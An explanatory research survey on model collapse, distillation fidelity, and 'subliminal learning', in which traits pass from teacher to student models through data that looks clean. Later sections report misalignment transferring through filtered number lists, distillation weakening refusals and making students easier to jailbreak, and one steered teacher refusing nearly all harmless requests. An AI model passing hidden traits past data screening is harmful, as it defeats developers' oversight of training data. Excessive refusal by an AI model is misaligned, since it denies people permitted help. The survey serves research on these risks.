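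Suppose the current model's mean is wrong by $\delta_t$. New real samples are right on average and new synthetic samples are wrong by $\delta_t$, so the batch as a whole is wrong by $(1-r_t)\delta_t$. The older samples in the pool are wrong by $\delta_t$ on average, because the model took its mean from them. The expected error of the next model is therefore

$$\frac{N_t\,\delta_t+b_t(1-r_t)\,\delta_t}{N_{t+1}}=\left(1-\frac{r_t b_t}{N_{t+1}}\right)\delta_t$$

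Each round removes a fraction of the inherited error, and that fraction is the fresh real data's share of the whole pool. Over many rounds these factors multiply. Their product tends to zero exactly when the fractions add up to infinity:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{r_t b_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty$$

Each batch also adds sampling noise, which increases the expected squared error by at most $b_t/N_{t+1}^2$ times the real variance. These increases sum to at most $1/N_1$ times the real variance, and later rounds shrink them too. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the same condition determines whether the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution converge to the truth.

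With equal batches, $b_t/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$. A fixed real share $r$ then gives the sum $r(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$, which is infinite however small $r$ is, so any fixed share is enough. The weights on the noise are about $1/t^2$ and have a finite sum, while those on the corrections are about $1/t$ and add up without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of $1/\ln(t+2)$ works, but $1/\sqrt t$ falls too fast. With no fresh real data, the mean's expected squared error never vanishes, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

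Convergence can still be extremely slow. If $N$ is the size of the pool and $r$ is the real share of each batch, the inherited squared error falls as $N^{-2r}$, while the squared error from sampling noise cannot fall faster than $N^{-1}$. When more than half of each batch is real, the sampling noise falls more slowly, so the total error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. When more than half is synthetic, the inherited error falls more slowly, and halving the squared error takes $2^{1/(2r)}$ times as much data, which is 32 times at a real share of 10% and about $10^{15}$ times at 1%.

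Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of English pages dated after ChatGPT's release. If the threshold applied to language models, new web text might still be on the better side of it, but its AI share is growing.

### One chain worked through

In a chain that starts with 20 real samples and adds 10 a round, one of them real on average, the first model's squared error is $1/20$, or 0.05, times the real variance. In the first round, the inherited error shrinks to $29/30$ of its size, which brings its square down to 0.047. Sampling noise adds $10/30^2$, or 0.011, for a total of 0.058. The exact formula includes a small correction that lowers this to 0.057, so the model is slightly worse than before.

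The error keeps rising for a few rounds, peaks at about 25% above its starting level, and then declines. After 100,000 rounds the pool holds a million samples, about 100,000 of them real, but the estimated mean is only about as accurate as the average of 85 real samples. If six in ten new samples had been real, the estimate from a pool of the same size would have been as accurate as the average of more than 200,000 real samples.

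Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing synthetic samples helps most when they make up most of the data but real data still arrive. In the chain where one sample in ten is real, perfect detection would be equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in useful data.

They also trained a diffusion model on 5,000 small photographs, then added 5,000 images to the pool in each of eight rounds. They scored each model by a distance between real and generated images, which started at 33.8. The distance rose to 39.7 when no new photographs were added. By the time the pool held 15,000 images, the distance had fallen by 19.9 when all the added images were real, by 16.7 when three-quarters were real, and by 6.8 when one-quarter were real.

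This matches the order the theory predicts, but Turgeman and Tirer ran each setting only once. They also changed the training procedure partway through the one-quarter chain. When the synthetic share was large, the distance eventually stopped falling, whereas the theory predicts that it will keep falling slowly forever.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement about collapse is over what the word means. Alemohammad and colleagues kept the original photographs in one of their chains of face generators, and the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the photographs only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same curve and concluded that keeping them avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues say the two teams disagree because Alemohammad's counted any rise in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's counted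 only a rise without limit.

They found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or rises without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks, its separate groups vanish or merge, its rare cases disappear, or the model generates things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

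Whether a chain has collapsed can depend on the definition used. In a 2023 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues, perplexity rose, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues classify this as collapse only because later models produced text that the first model never would have.

They then weighted the published results by how closely each matched real pretraining, in which computing power, data quantity and data quality all rise and old data remain available. They predict that average error will not rise catastrophically or without limit. They also predict that scaling laws may change and that some rare cases and groups will be lost, though they cannot say how many or how fast. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the original accumulation paper, so the team was partly judging how realistic its own assumptions were.

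In their forecast about rare cases, they concede much of what the pessimists fear. They say nobody had yet established how keeping old data affects measures other than average error. The word-counting model from the previous section gives a partial answer. Under replacement, a word that occurs once in the original text has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. Under accumulation it cannot vanish, because the original text stays in the pool. But there is about a 6% chance that no later model writes it, in which case its share of the pool falls to a tenth of what it was. A real language model may fail to learn a word that rare, just as the face generator stopped drawing glasses.

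### Checking synthetic data before training

Fresh information can also come from checking what a model wrote. A program that runs generated code against tests will reject faulty code whichever model produced it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) cites three studies, led by Feng, Ferbach and Amin, in which even minimal feedback based on the ground truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse.

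Wu and colleagues reached a related conclusion for networks of models. Errors stay under control if every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a stable source. That source can be real data or a model trained once on real data and then left unchanged. This helps explain why distillation works even when the student model is trained only on its teacher's answers.

Checking outputs protects only the qualities that are checked, so code that passes every test can still be monotonous. Selecting outputs by taste is riskier because it favours typical ones. The title of the paper led by Ferbach says that training on curated data "provably" optimises human preferences, which is a different aim from matching the original distribution.

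In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose synthetic samples that move the next model's estimates closer to the estimates from samples labelled as good. They say this prevents collapse even if the sample size never grows, but their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero over time, which normally requires growing samples. The guarantee also covers only simple families of distributions and depends on reliable labels.

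### Where the guarantees stop

Barzilai and Shamir studied accumulation for maximum-likelihood fitting in general, with no real data added after the start. They proved that every model in the chain stays close to the truth with high probability if the number of samples per generation, $n$, grows at least as fast as a certain power of the logarithm of the number of generations. The distance from the truth shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The proof also assumes that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the distribution, and that the data contain information about every parameter.

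Without such conditions, a chain can collapse almost immediately even when all the original data stay in the pool. In one of their examples, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The family of models also allows some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a movable spike that narrows as the model gives this region more probability. The first model mistakenly puts a probability of roughly $1/n$ there, so when it generates $n$ samples, at least one has a fair chance of landing in the region. The next model can make that sample very probable by centring a very narrow spike on it, which requires moving a substantial share of its probability to the region.

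Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and think collapse this fast is unlikely without such abrupt changes. They believe neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. It is doubtful that large networks meet the condition on information, since many changes to their parameters hardly affect the output.

Bounded error can still make a model worse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation adds so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained on real data alone. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that avoiding collapse requires using considerably less generated data than original data.

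Turgeman and Tirer's theorem also seems to clash with *Strong Model Collapse*, which proved that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But the two results assume different sources of synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer's source improves every round because each new model learns from a better pool, whereas the source in *Strong Model Collapse* is fixed and always somewhat wrong.

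Language models on the web probably fall between these cases. They improve, but their developers also tune them to be polite and helpful, so they are not trying to reproduce the web's distribution. A constant bias of this kind changes the result. Suppose every model shifts what it writes by an amount $c$ from what it learned. In Turgeman and Tirer's chain, the error of the mean then settles at

$$\frac{1-r}{r}\,c$$

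instead of zero. This is $c$ when half of each batch is real and $9c$ when a tenth is. Fresh human text limits the effect of such a bias but does not remove it.

A Gaussian is also unusually easy to correct, because every real sample carries information about its mean. A language model can recover rare material that earlier models lost only if the fresh text includes it. A new page about football, for example, does nothing to restore a lost dialect. The overall share of real data does not measure whether such material is present.

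### What pretraining studies find

Controlled pretraining experiments test mixtures of real and synthetic text directly, though usually over a single generation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports a search for the mixtures that gave the lowest loss on evaluation text, across several model sizes and amounts of data. The best share depended on the kind of synthetic text:

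| Synthetic text mixed with web pages | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|
| High-quality rephrasings of web pages | About 30% at every scale tested |
| Rephrasings as questions and answers | About 50% for smaller configurations, falling towards 30% for larger ones |
| Textbook-style text | Often under 5% for smaller configurations, rising with scale |

Rephrased text worked in much larger amounts than textbook-style text, perhaps because it stays closer to what people wrote.

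*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes experiments for a future in which real text is scarce. A generator rewrites each real document several times in the style of Wikipedia. A model with 300 million parameters then trains on two streams. One contains only the real documents, and the other combines them with their rewrites, so the originals keep appearing even in the nominally synthetic stream, much as they do under accumulation. The average rewrite has 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the average original, so rewriting probably drops some detail.

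The finding that a 30% synthetic share works best is compatible with the proof that even tiny synthetic shares can halt progress. The proof describes what happens as data grow without limit, while these experiments compare mixtures at a fixed budget, where a model may learn more from a clear rephrasing than from a messy web page. The experiments also do not show that 30% is safe for a chain of models, because they chose mixtures by average loss, which is barely affected by rare material, and did not use the resulting models to write the next training set.

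## How much of a teacher a student copies

Whether a mistake or habit passes down a chain depends on how closely each student copies its teacher, which researchers call fidelity. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a student can score as well as its teacher and still give different answers. In most experiments, students copy less than the word "distillation" suggests, and they copy some things far better than others.

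### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure is top-choice agreement, the share of test items on which teacher and student give the same answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten options each, and both models get 80 right. Their agreement depends on where the student's 20 mistakes fall:

| The student's mistakes | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the teacher's | 80 | 20 | 100% |
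| Unrelated to the teacher's | 64 | 0.4 on average | 64% |
| Never on the same questions | 60 | 0 | 60% |

A student not trained on the teacher's outputs could still agree with it on 64 questions, because both are usually right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) control for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by training a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and checking how often it agrees with the first teacher. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence of copying. The cases in the table differ much more in how many of the teacher's mistakes the student repeats than in overall agreement. The student repeats all 20 mistakes in the top row and almost none in the others.

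Top choices ignore the rest of the probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's, and the divergence is zero only if they are identical. If the teacher gives three options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 90%, 5% and 5%, both rank the same option first, but the divergence is 0.36 because the student gives the other two options a total of only 10%, compared with the teacher's 40%.

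Language models usually sample their answers, so even a perfect copy of a teacher would sometimes differ from the teacher's recorded answers. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a correction that divides the student's agreement with the teacher's recorded decisions by the teacher's agreement with itself when it decides again. Over 1,998 decisions, the teacher matched its own record about 94% of the time when given one set of information and 79% when given another, on a score that weights both possible decisions equally. A student that scored 75% would have a ratio of about 0.80 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. However, the ratio can exceed 1. A teacher that answers yes 70% of the time agrees with itself in 58% of repeats, while a student that always answers yes agrees with the teacher 70% of the time.

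For longer answers, *ResOPD* (2026) reports the probability the teacher assigns to the student's text. During training on mathematics, the average negative log-probability fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 per token, which means a typical token's probability rose from about 63% to 70%. But a student can also improve this score by writing only the teacher's most typical text, so a better score may reflect lost variety rather than closer copying.

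### Students that could match their teachers and do not

Stanton and colleagues mostly worked with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the correct labels. In many experiments, teacher and student had the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible.

With a very small network for handwritten digits, a student given enough images agreed with its teacher on over 99% of the test. With ResNet-56, a much deeper network, agreement on test photographs stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set. A student that copies its teacher perfectly cannot be more accurate than the teacher. The ResNet-56 student was more accurate at first, but it lost that advantage as it came to resemble its teacher more.

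Fidelity matters more when the teacher is much better than the student could become alone. Stanton and colleagues tested this case with a teacher that averaged the probabilities of five networks. The best of many training recipes produced 86% agreement between student and teacher. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

More data and larger students helped only slightly, so the researchers checked whether students matched the teacher on the images they trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher with the same architecture on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Training failed to find a solution that fully matched the teacher, even though the teacher's own weights were one.

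To find out why, they started students at a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ and random weights $\theta_R$:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_T+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, students settled in a different and worse region of the loss surface than the teacher's. At 0.375 they settled in the teacher's region and agreed with the teacher almost completely. Fine-tuning a copy of a model therefore differs greatly from training a student only on its outputs, because the copy starts with the teacher's weights ($\lambda=1$) and the student usually starts far from them.

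Agreement between student and teacher was 77% whether or not the student started from the weights the teacher had before its own training. Shared starting weights may still matter for traits that pass through unrelated data, which the next section covers.

### Repeated copying as smoothing

A chain can lose detail even if every student is trained on every input and there is no sampling error. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture and each model's predictions become the next one's training targets.

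In their theory, each student picks the smoothest function that misses its targets by no more than a fixed average squared error $\epsilon$. Any set of targets is a sum of patterns, some broad and some fine. In round $t$, training multiplies the strength of pattern $k$ by

$$\frac{d_k}{c_t+d_k}$$

where $d_k$ is large for the patterns that the smoothness penalty favours and small for those it discourages, and $c_t$ is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. With $c_t$ held at 0.1, the shares that survive are:

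| Pattern | $d_k$ | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| Intermediate | 1 | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| Fine | 0.1 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The true process speeds up because $c_t$ grows as the targets shrink. Eventually the targets are so small that predicting zero everywhere falls within the tolerance, and the chain collapses to zero. If the tolerance were exactly zero, every student would reproduce its teacher.

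Random noise in the labels is mostly in the fine patterns, so the first rounds of self-distillation can improve a model. Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to eleven noisy points from a sine wave. Self-distillation first brought the curve closer to the sine wave, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after four fits. When they ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers, accuracy on the training labels dropped over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and later fell. Their theory covers kernel regression, which resembles only very wide neural networks, so the classifier experiments are better evidence for ordinary networks.

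An odd mistake on a handful of inputs is an example of this fine structure. If language models behave similarly, repeated copying would tend to erase the peculiar errors that are most useful for tracing which models were trained on which others' outputs.

### Style passes more easily than facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. They compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to estimate the best possible match:

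| | Before imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

By these measures, the students had copied most of ChatGPT's style. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When the researchers instead trained the student on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers like those in the test, it scored 27.

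The difference probably arises because nearly every answer in the training text shows the teacher's tone and layout, while any given fact appears in few answers or none. Gudibande and colleagues add that training a model on facts it doesn't already know may teach it to guess. A student can therefore make errors that its teacher never made, and state them in the teacher's confident tone.

The paper's pessimistic conclusion about imitation in general has held up less well than its finding about coverage. DeepSeek later trained its small Qwen student on over a hundred times as many examples as the paper's targeted set contained. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) reports that students of reasoning models still largely follow the teacher's distribution on new questions, at least when they continue text that the teacher began.

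### Better teachers are harder to copy

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the teacher's full probabilities. They predict the student's loss $L_S$ on real text (the logarithm of its perplexity) from the teacher's loss $L_T$, the student's parameter count $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

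$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by training on real text alone, and the other letters are fitted constants. Everything after $L_T$ is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's, which grows as the teacher improves relative to the student.

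For a student with 198 million parameters and 4 billion training tokens, the published constants give a perplexity of about 14.4 when the teacher's is 12.2. If the teacher's perplexity falls to 7.4, the student's falls only to 12.7. Past some point, a better teacher makes the student worse, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. The divergence between teacher and student grew with the teacher's ability in every case they tested.

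Some students did better than their teachers, mostly when they were larger and had a moderate amount of data. With more data they converged on the teacher and lost the advantage, as in Stanton's experiments. The formula can't represent these cases because the shortfall it predicts is never negative.

### Copying a teacher's flaws

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, built a short chain of models. To have a truth they could measure, they defined the outputs of one model, an oracle with 3 billion parameters, as correct. A teacher with 800 million parameters learned from the oracle's answers, and a student with 250 million learned first from the oracle's answers and then from the teacher's probabilities.

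In one experiment, the student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of 200,000 summaries that the teacher had written. On new prompts, it kept moving closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle, which represented the truth, first fell and then rose. Ordinary overfitting doesn't fully explain the rise, since it would also have made the student worse at matching the teacher on new prompts. The effect disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training. It did little harm in the first three epochs, and more varied prompts reduced it.

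Later work found that training on fresh text from the student, as on-policy distillation does, also has a problem, because the student can change what the teacher is responding to. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that students start repeating themselves and the teacher then predicts more repetition too. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between the two models 63-fold without improving the reasoning. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a teacher gave high scores to rare, pathological answers and training made them common. Tiapkin's short summaries probably left less room for such failures than long chains of reasoning do.

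*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) directly counts the mistakes made by classifiers that identify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Distillation brought the student closer to the teacher in all 30 pairs tested and removed many more mistakes than it added. However, on some jets where a student trained alone would have done better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

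### Refusals and safety training

Students can copy a teacher's caution. Gudibande et al.'s imitation models produced less toxic text as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, partly because they learned to refuse requests in a similar way. Their training data came from real users, so it probably included requests that ChatGPT had refused.

Developers who distil for usefulness or reasoning often leave harmful requests out of the training data. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, which they had already learned to refuse. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) likewise finds that models systematically become less safe after simple distillation for reasoning. *DART* (2026)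 suggests that distillation may pass on explicit task knowledge but lose implicit constraints. It's also possible that the training text included no cases where the teacher's constraints applied.

Including safety examples doesn't reliably solve this. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied students trained on stronger models' reasoning about safety. The students remained less safe than their teachers and kept unsafe behaviour from their own base models. A student can therefore inherit a fault from its base model that its teacher doesn't have.

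*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's refusals made some of them easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. Changing the training data reversed the damage for two models and reduced it for a third, but mathematical reasoning still got worse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one student's safety score rose by 25.3% after it trained on another model's safety data, but its reasoning also got worse.

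Sometimes a student does not copy a flaw in its teacher's safety behaviour. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered its teacher towards refusal, so the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Its students became safer without refusing harmless requests too often.

Ordinary test scores can miss all these changes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what distillation removed as well as the score it preserved. Some losses can be repaired. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), Shubham, Vyas and colleagues improved small GPT-2 students' results on a measure of ethical judgement by 5 to 9% without using the original distillation data, while perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%.

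### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A student's calibration depends heavily on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, like their teachers. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and more training made this worse. When the teacher gives two words similar probabilities, these students are trained only on the likelier one, so they can't learn that the other was almost as likely.

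A student trained on a teacher's full probabilities also learns its bad calibration. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered algebra questions with 74.5% average confidence and 44.7% accuracy. Its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, so it inherited much of the teacher's overconfidence. Another student learned from a small classifier that read the teacher's internal activity instead of its answers. That student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which suggests that the teacher's internal activity reflected its chance of being right more accurately than its outputs did.

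A teacher's confidence can also be justified by evidence that the student cannot see. Some developers give the teacher extra material, such as a worked solution, while it guides a student that has only the question. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) shows that the student then learns the teacher's certainty without the evidence behind it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration as largely untested for agents, which act over many steps.

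### What this does to a chain

Suppose a first model makes 20 mistakes on a test. Each later model repeats 60% of its teacher's mistakes, corrects the rest and adds six new ones. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any such rates:

| Generation | Total mistakes | Left from the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 20 |
| 1 student later | 18 | 12 |
| 3 students later | 16 | 4 |
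| 5 students later | 15 | 2 |

The total number of mistakes barely changes after a while, so accuracy scores would look stable even as almost all of the original mistakes are replaced by new ones. Neighbouring models still share most of their mistakes, but the first and last models share few. Real mistakes probably differ in how easily they pass from one model to the next, and a few could last much longer than this average.

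Partial copying also makes it harder to establish that one model was trained on another's outputs. A student may lack many of its teacher's mistakes, and an unrelated model may agree with the teacher almost as often as the student does. Students copy some features more reliably than others. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared phrases were an unreliable guide to a student's teacher, but that students did copy their teachers' preferred sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

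## Hidden traits in data that look clean

The students in the previous section copied traits that a reader could find in their training text, such as a teacher's tone or refusals, but students can also acquire traits that no reader can find there. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A developer who removes every visible sign of a trait from a teacher's outputs may still pass the trait on.

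### The owl experiment

In the best-known version, the researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model reads before any question) to tell the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student starts from the same base model and trains only on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. It then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

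*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60% success rate for owls in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when they gave it the trait by fine-tuning instead of a prompt. The traits they studied included misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour. Harmful traits can survive data screening. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), 29.55% of a student's valid answers were misaligned after it trained on cleaned number lists from a malicious teacher.

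Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so a control student trains on numbers from the same model without the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes further checks from the original study. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, which suggests that the signal did not depend only on how often the teacher used each number. Cloud and colleagues also tried asking other language models to judge the data and putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, but neither method identified the trait.

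Traits mostly failed to pass through number data when the teacher and student came from different base models. The two share a base model when developers refine a model on its own outputs, but usually not when they distil another company's model.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. It rests on three assumptions:

- Teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$.
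- The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own objective, such as preferring owls. If $L_T$ is the loss for that objective and $g=\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, the teacher's new weights are $\theta_T=\theta_0-\varepsilon g$.
- The student takes one small gradient step, of size $\eta$, towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs $x$, which can come from anywhere.

The theorem says that the student's step cannot raise its loss on the teacher's objective, although the student never trains on that objective. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (a different pair from the authors of the gene-screening study), restate the core of the argument. A small change in the weights changes the outputs roughly in proportion, so the teacher's outputs on $x$ move by $-\varepsilon J_x g$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student minimises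 half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its step is

$$\Delta\theta_S=-\eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^{\top}J_x\right]g$$

and the student's loss on the teacher's objective changes by about

$$g^{\top}\Delta\theta_S=-\eta\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J_x g\rVert^2\le 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the loss falls unless the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged. The argument holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. The sign is the same for the cross-entropy loss that language models use.

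For example, suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, its liking for owls is $u+v$, and its output on number tasks is $u$. If both of the teacher's weights rise by 0.1, its liking for owls rises by 0.2. A student that learns to match the teacher's number output raises $u$ by 0.1 and leaves $v$ alone, so it acquires half of the teacher's new liking without training on any data about owls. If the number output were $u-v$, the teacher's two changes would cancel and the student would learn nothing. The theorem needs a shared start because in a student with different wiring, whose number output is still $u$ but whose liking for owls is $v-u$, matching the teacher's numbers would reduce that liking.

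The theorem covers a single step, after which the student's weights no longer match the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a full training run. It uses a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with three meaningless outputs added to the usual ten. The teacher learned to recognise digits through the ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the same random weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% by chance.

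The student's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would have taught it digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly towards it on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

Little may transfer even when the teacher and student share the same starting weights. In one of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student trained only to match the teacher's outputs on digits. A very narrow network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider networks picked up less. Two convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, picked up essentially none. In networks like these, the weights that matter for clothes seem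 to have little effect on the digit outputs. Transfer also weakened when the teacher's weights had moved very far from their starting values.

The theorem and the owl experiment also differ in how the teacher gets its trait. The theorem covers teachers that acquired a trait by fine-tuning. A teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so it has taken no gradient step. For prompted teachers, the theorem is at most an analogy, unless the prompt acts on the model much as a change of weights would.

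### Where the signal is in the data

Zur and colleagues proposed that the preference passes from teacher to student through entangled tokens. A language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its internal representation, so it cannot adjust every token's probability independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to write "owl".

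The link between an animal and its entangled numbers worked without any training. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. In most of the original datasets, the animal's entangled numbers appeared more often than they did in the datasets for other animals. But when the teacher could choose only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, which excludes most entangled numbers, transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28% instead of disappearing.

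Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that entanglement is not necessary for the effect. They traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one predict the same digit, so the student learns nothing there about which teacher wrote the list. Leaving the divergence tokens out of training removed the effect.

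Tests in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) support this. For most animals and models, filtering out divergence tokens worked better than general methods for tracing a behaviour back to training examples. However, finding these tokens requires comparison teachers with other biases, and a developer who does not know which trait to look for has none.

Divergence tokens and entanglement could both play a part, since an entangled number could be one of the tokens on which teachers differ. Neither idea explains why training on a few digits should change a student's favourite animal as well as its choice of digits.

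### What the student learns from it

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the owl-style system prompt causes in the teacher's activations, and found that this one vector could largely replace the prompt. Adding a fixed vector inside a network is much like changing some of its constants, so this finding also brings prompted teachers closer to the theorem's conditions.

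They then removed the vector from a prompted teacher while it was writing numbers, and its students acquired almost none of the trait. When they used the vector without any prompt, students acquired the trait. Training shifted the students along a similar vector, and undoing that shift removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. The rest presumably has some other source.

This explains why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals in Qwen, students tended to acquire a preference more when its vector could steer the untrained model more strongly (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and none of these preferences transferred.

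It also suggests why different base models rarely pass traits to each other through numbers. The vector has both a meaningful effect, such as making the model like cats, and meaningless side effects on which numbers the model outputs, and those side effects depend on the model. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, an open model from another family, towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had generated.

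Liu and colleagues concentrate on how weak signals build up during training. They define the preference gap of an answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ as

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid s,p)-\log P(r\mid s_0,p)$$

where $s$ is the biased system prompt and $s_0$ a neutral one. If a biased teacher writes the answers, the average gap is the KL divergence between its biased and neutral distributions, which is never negative. On average, then, its answers are more probable under the bias than without it, whatever they are about.

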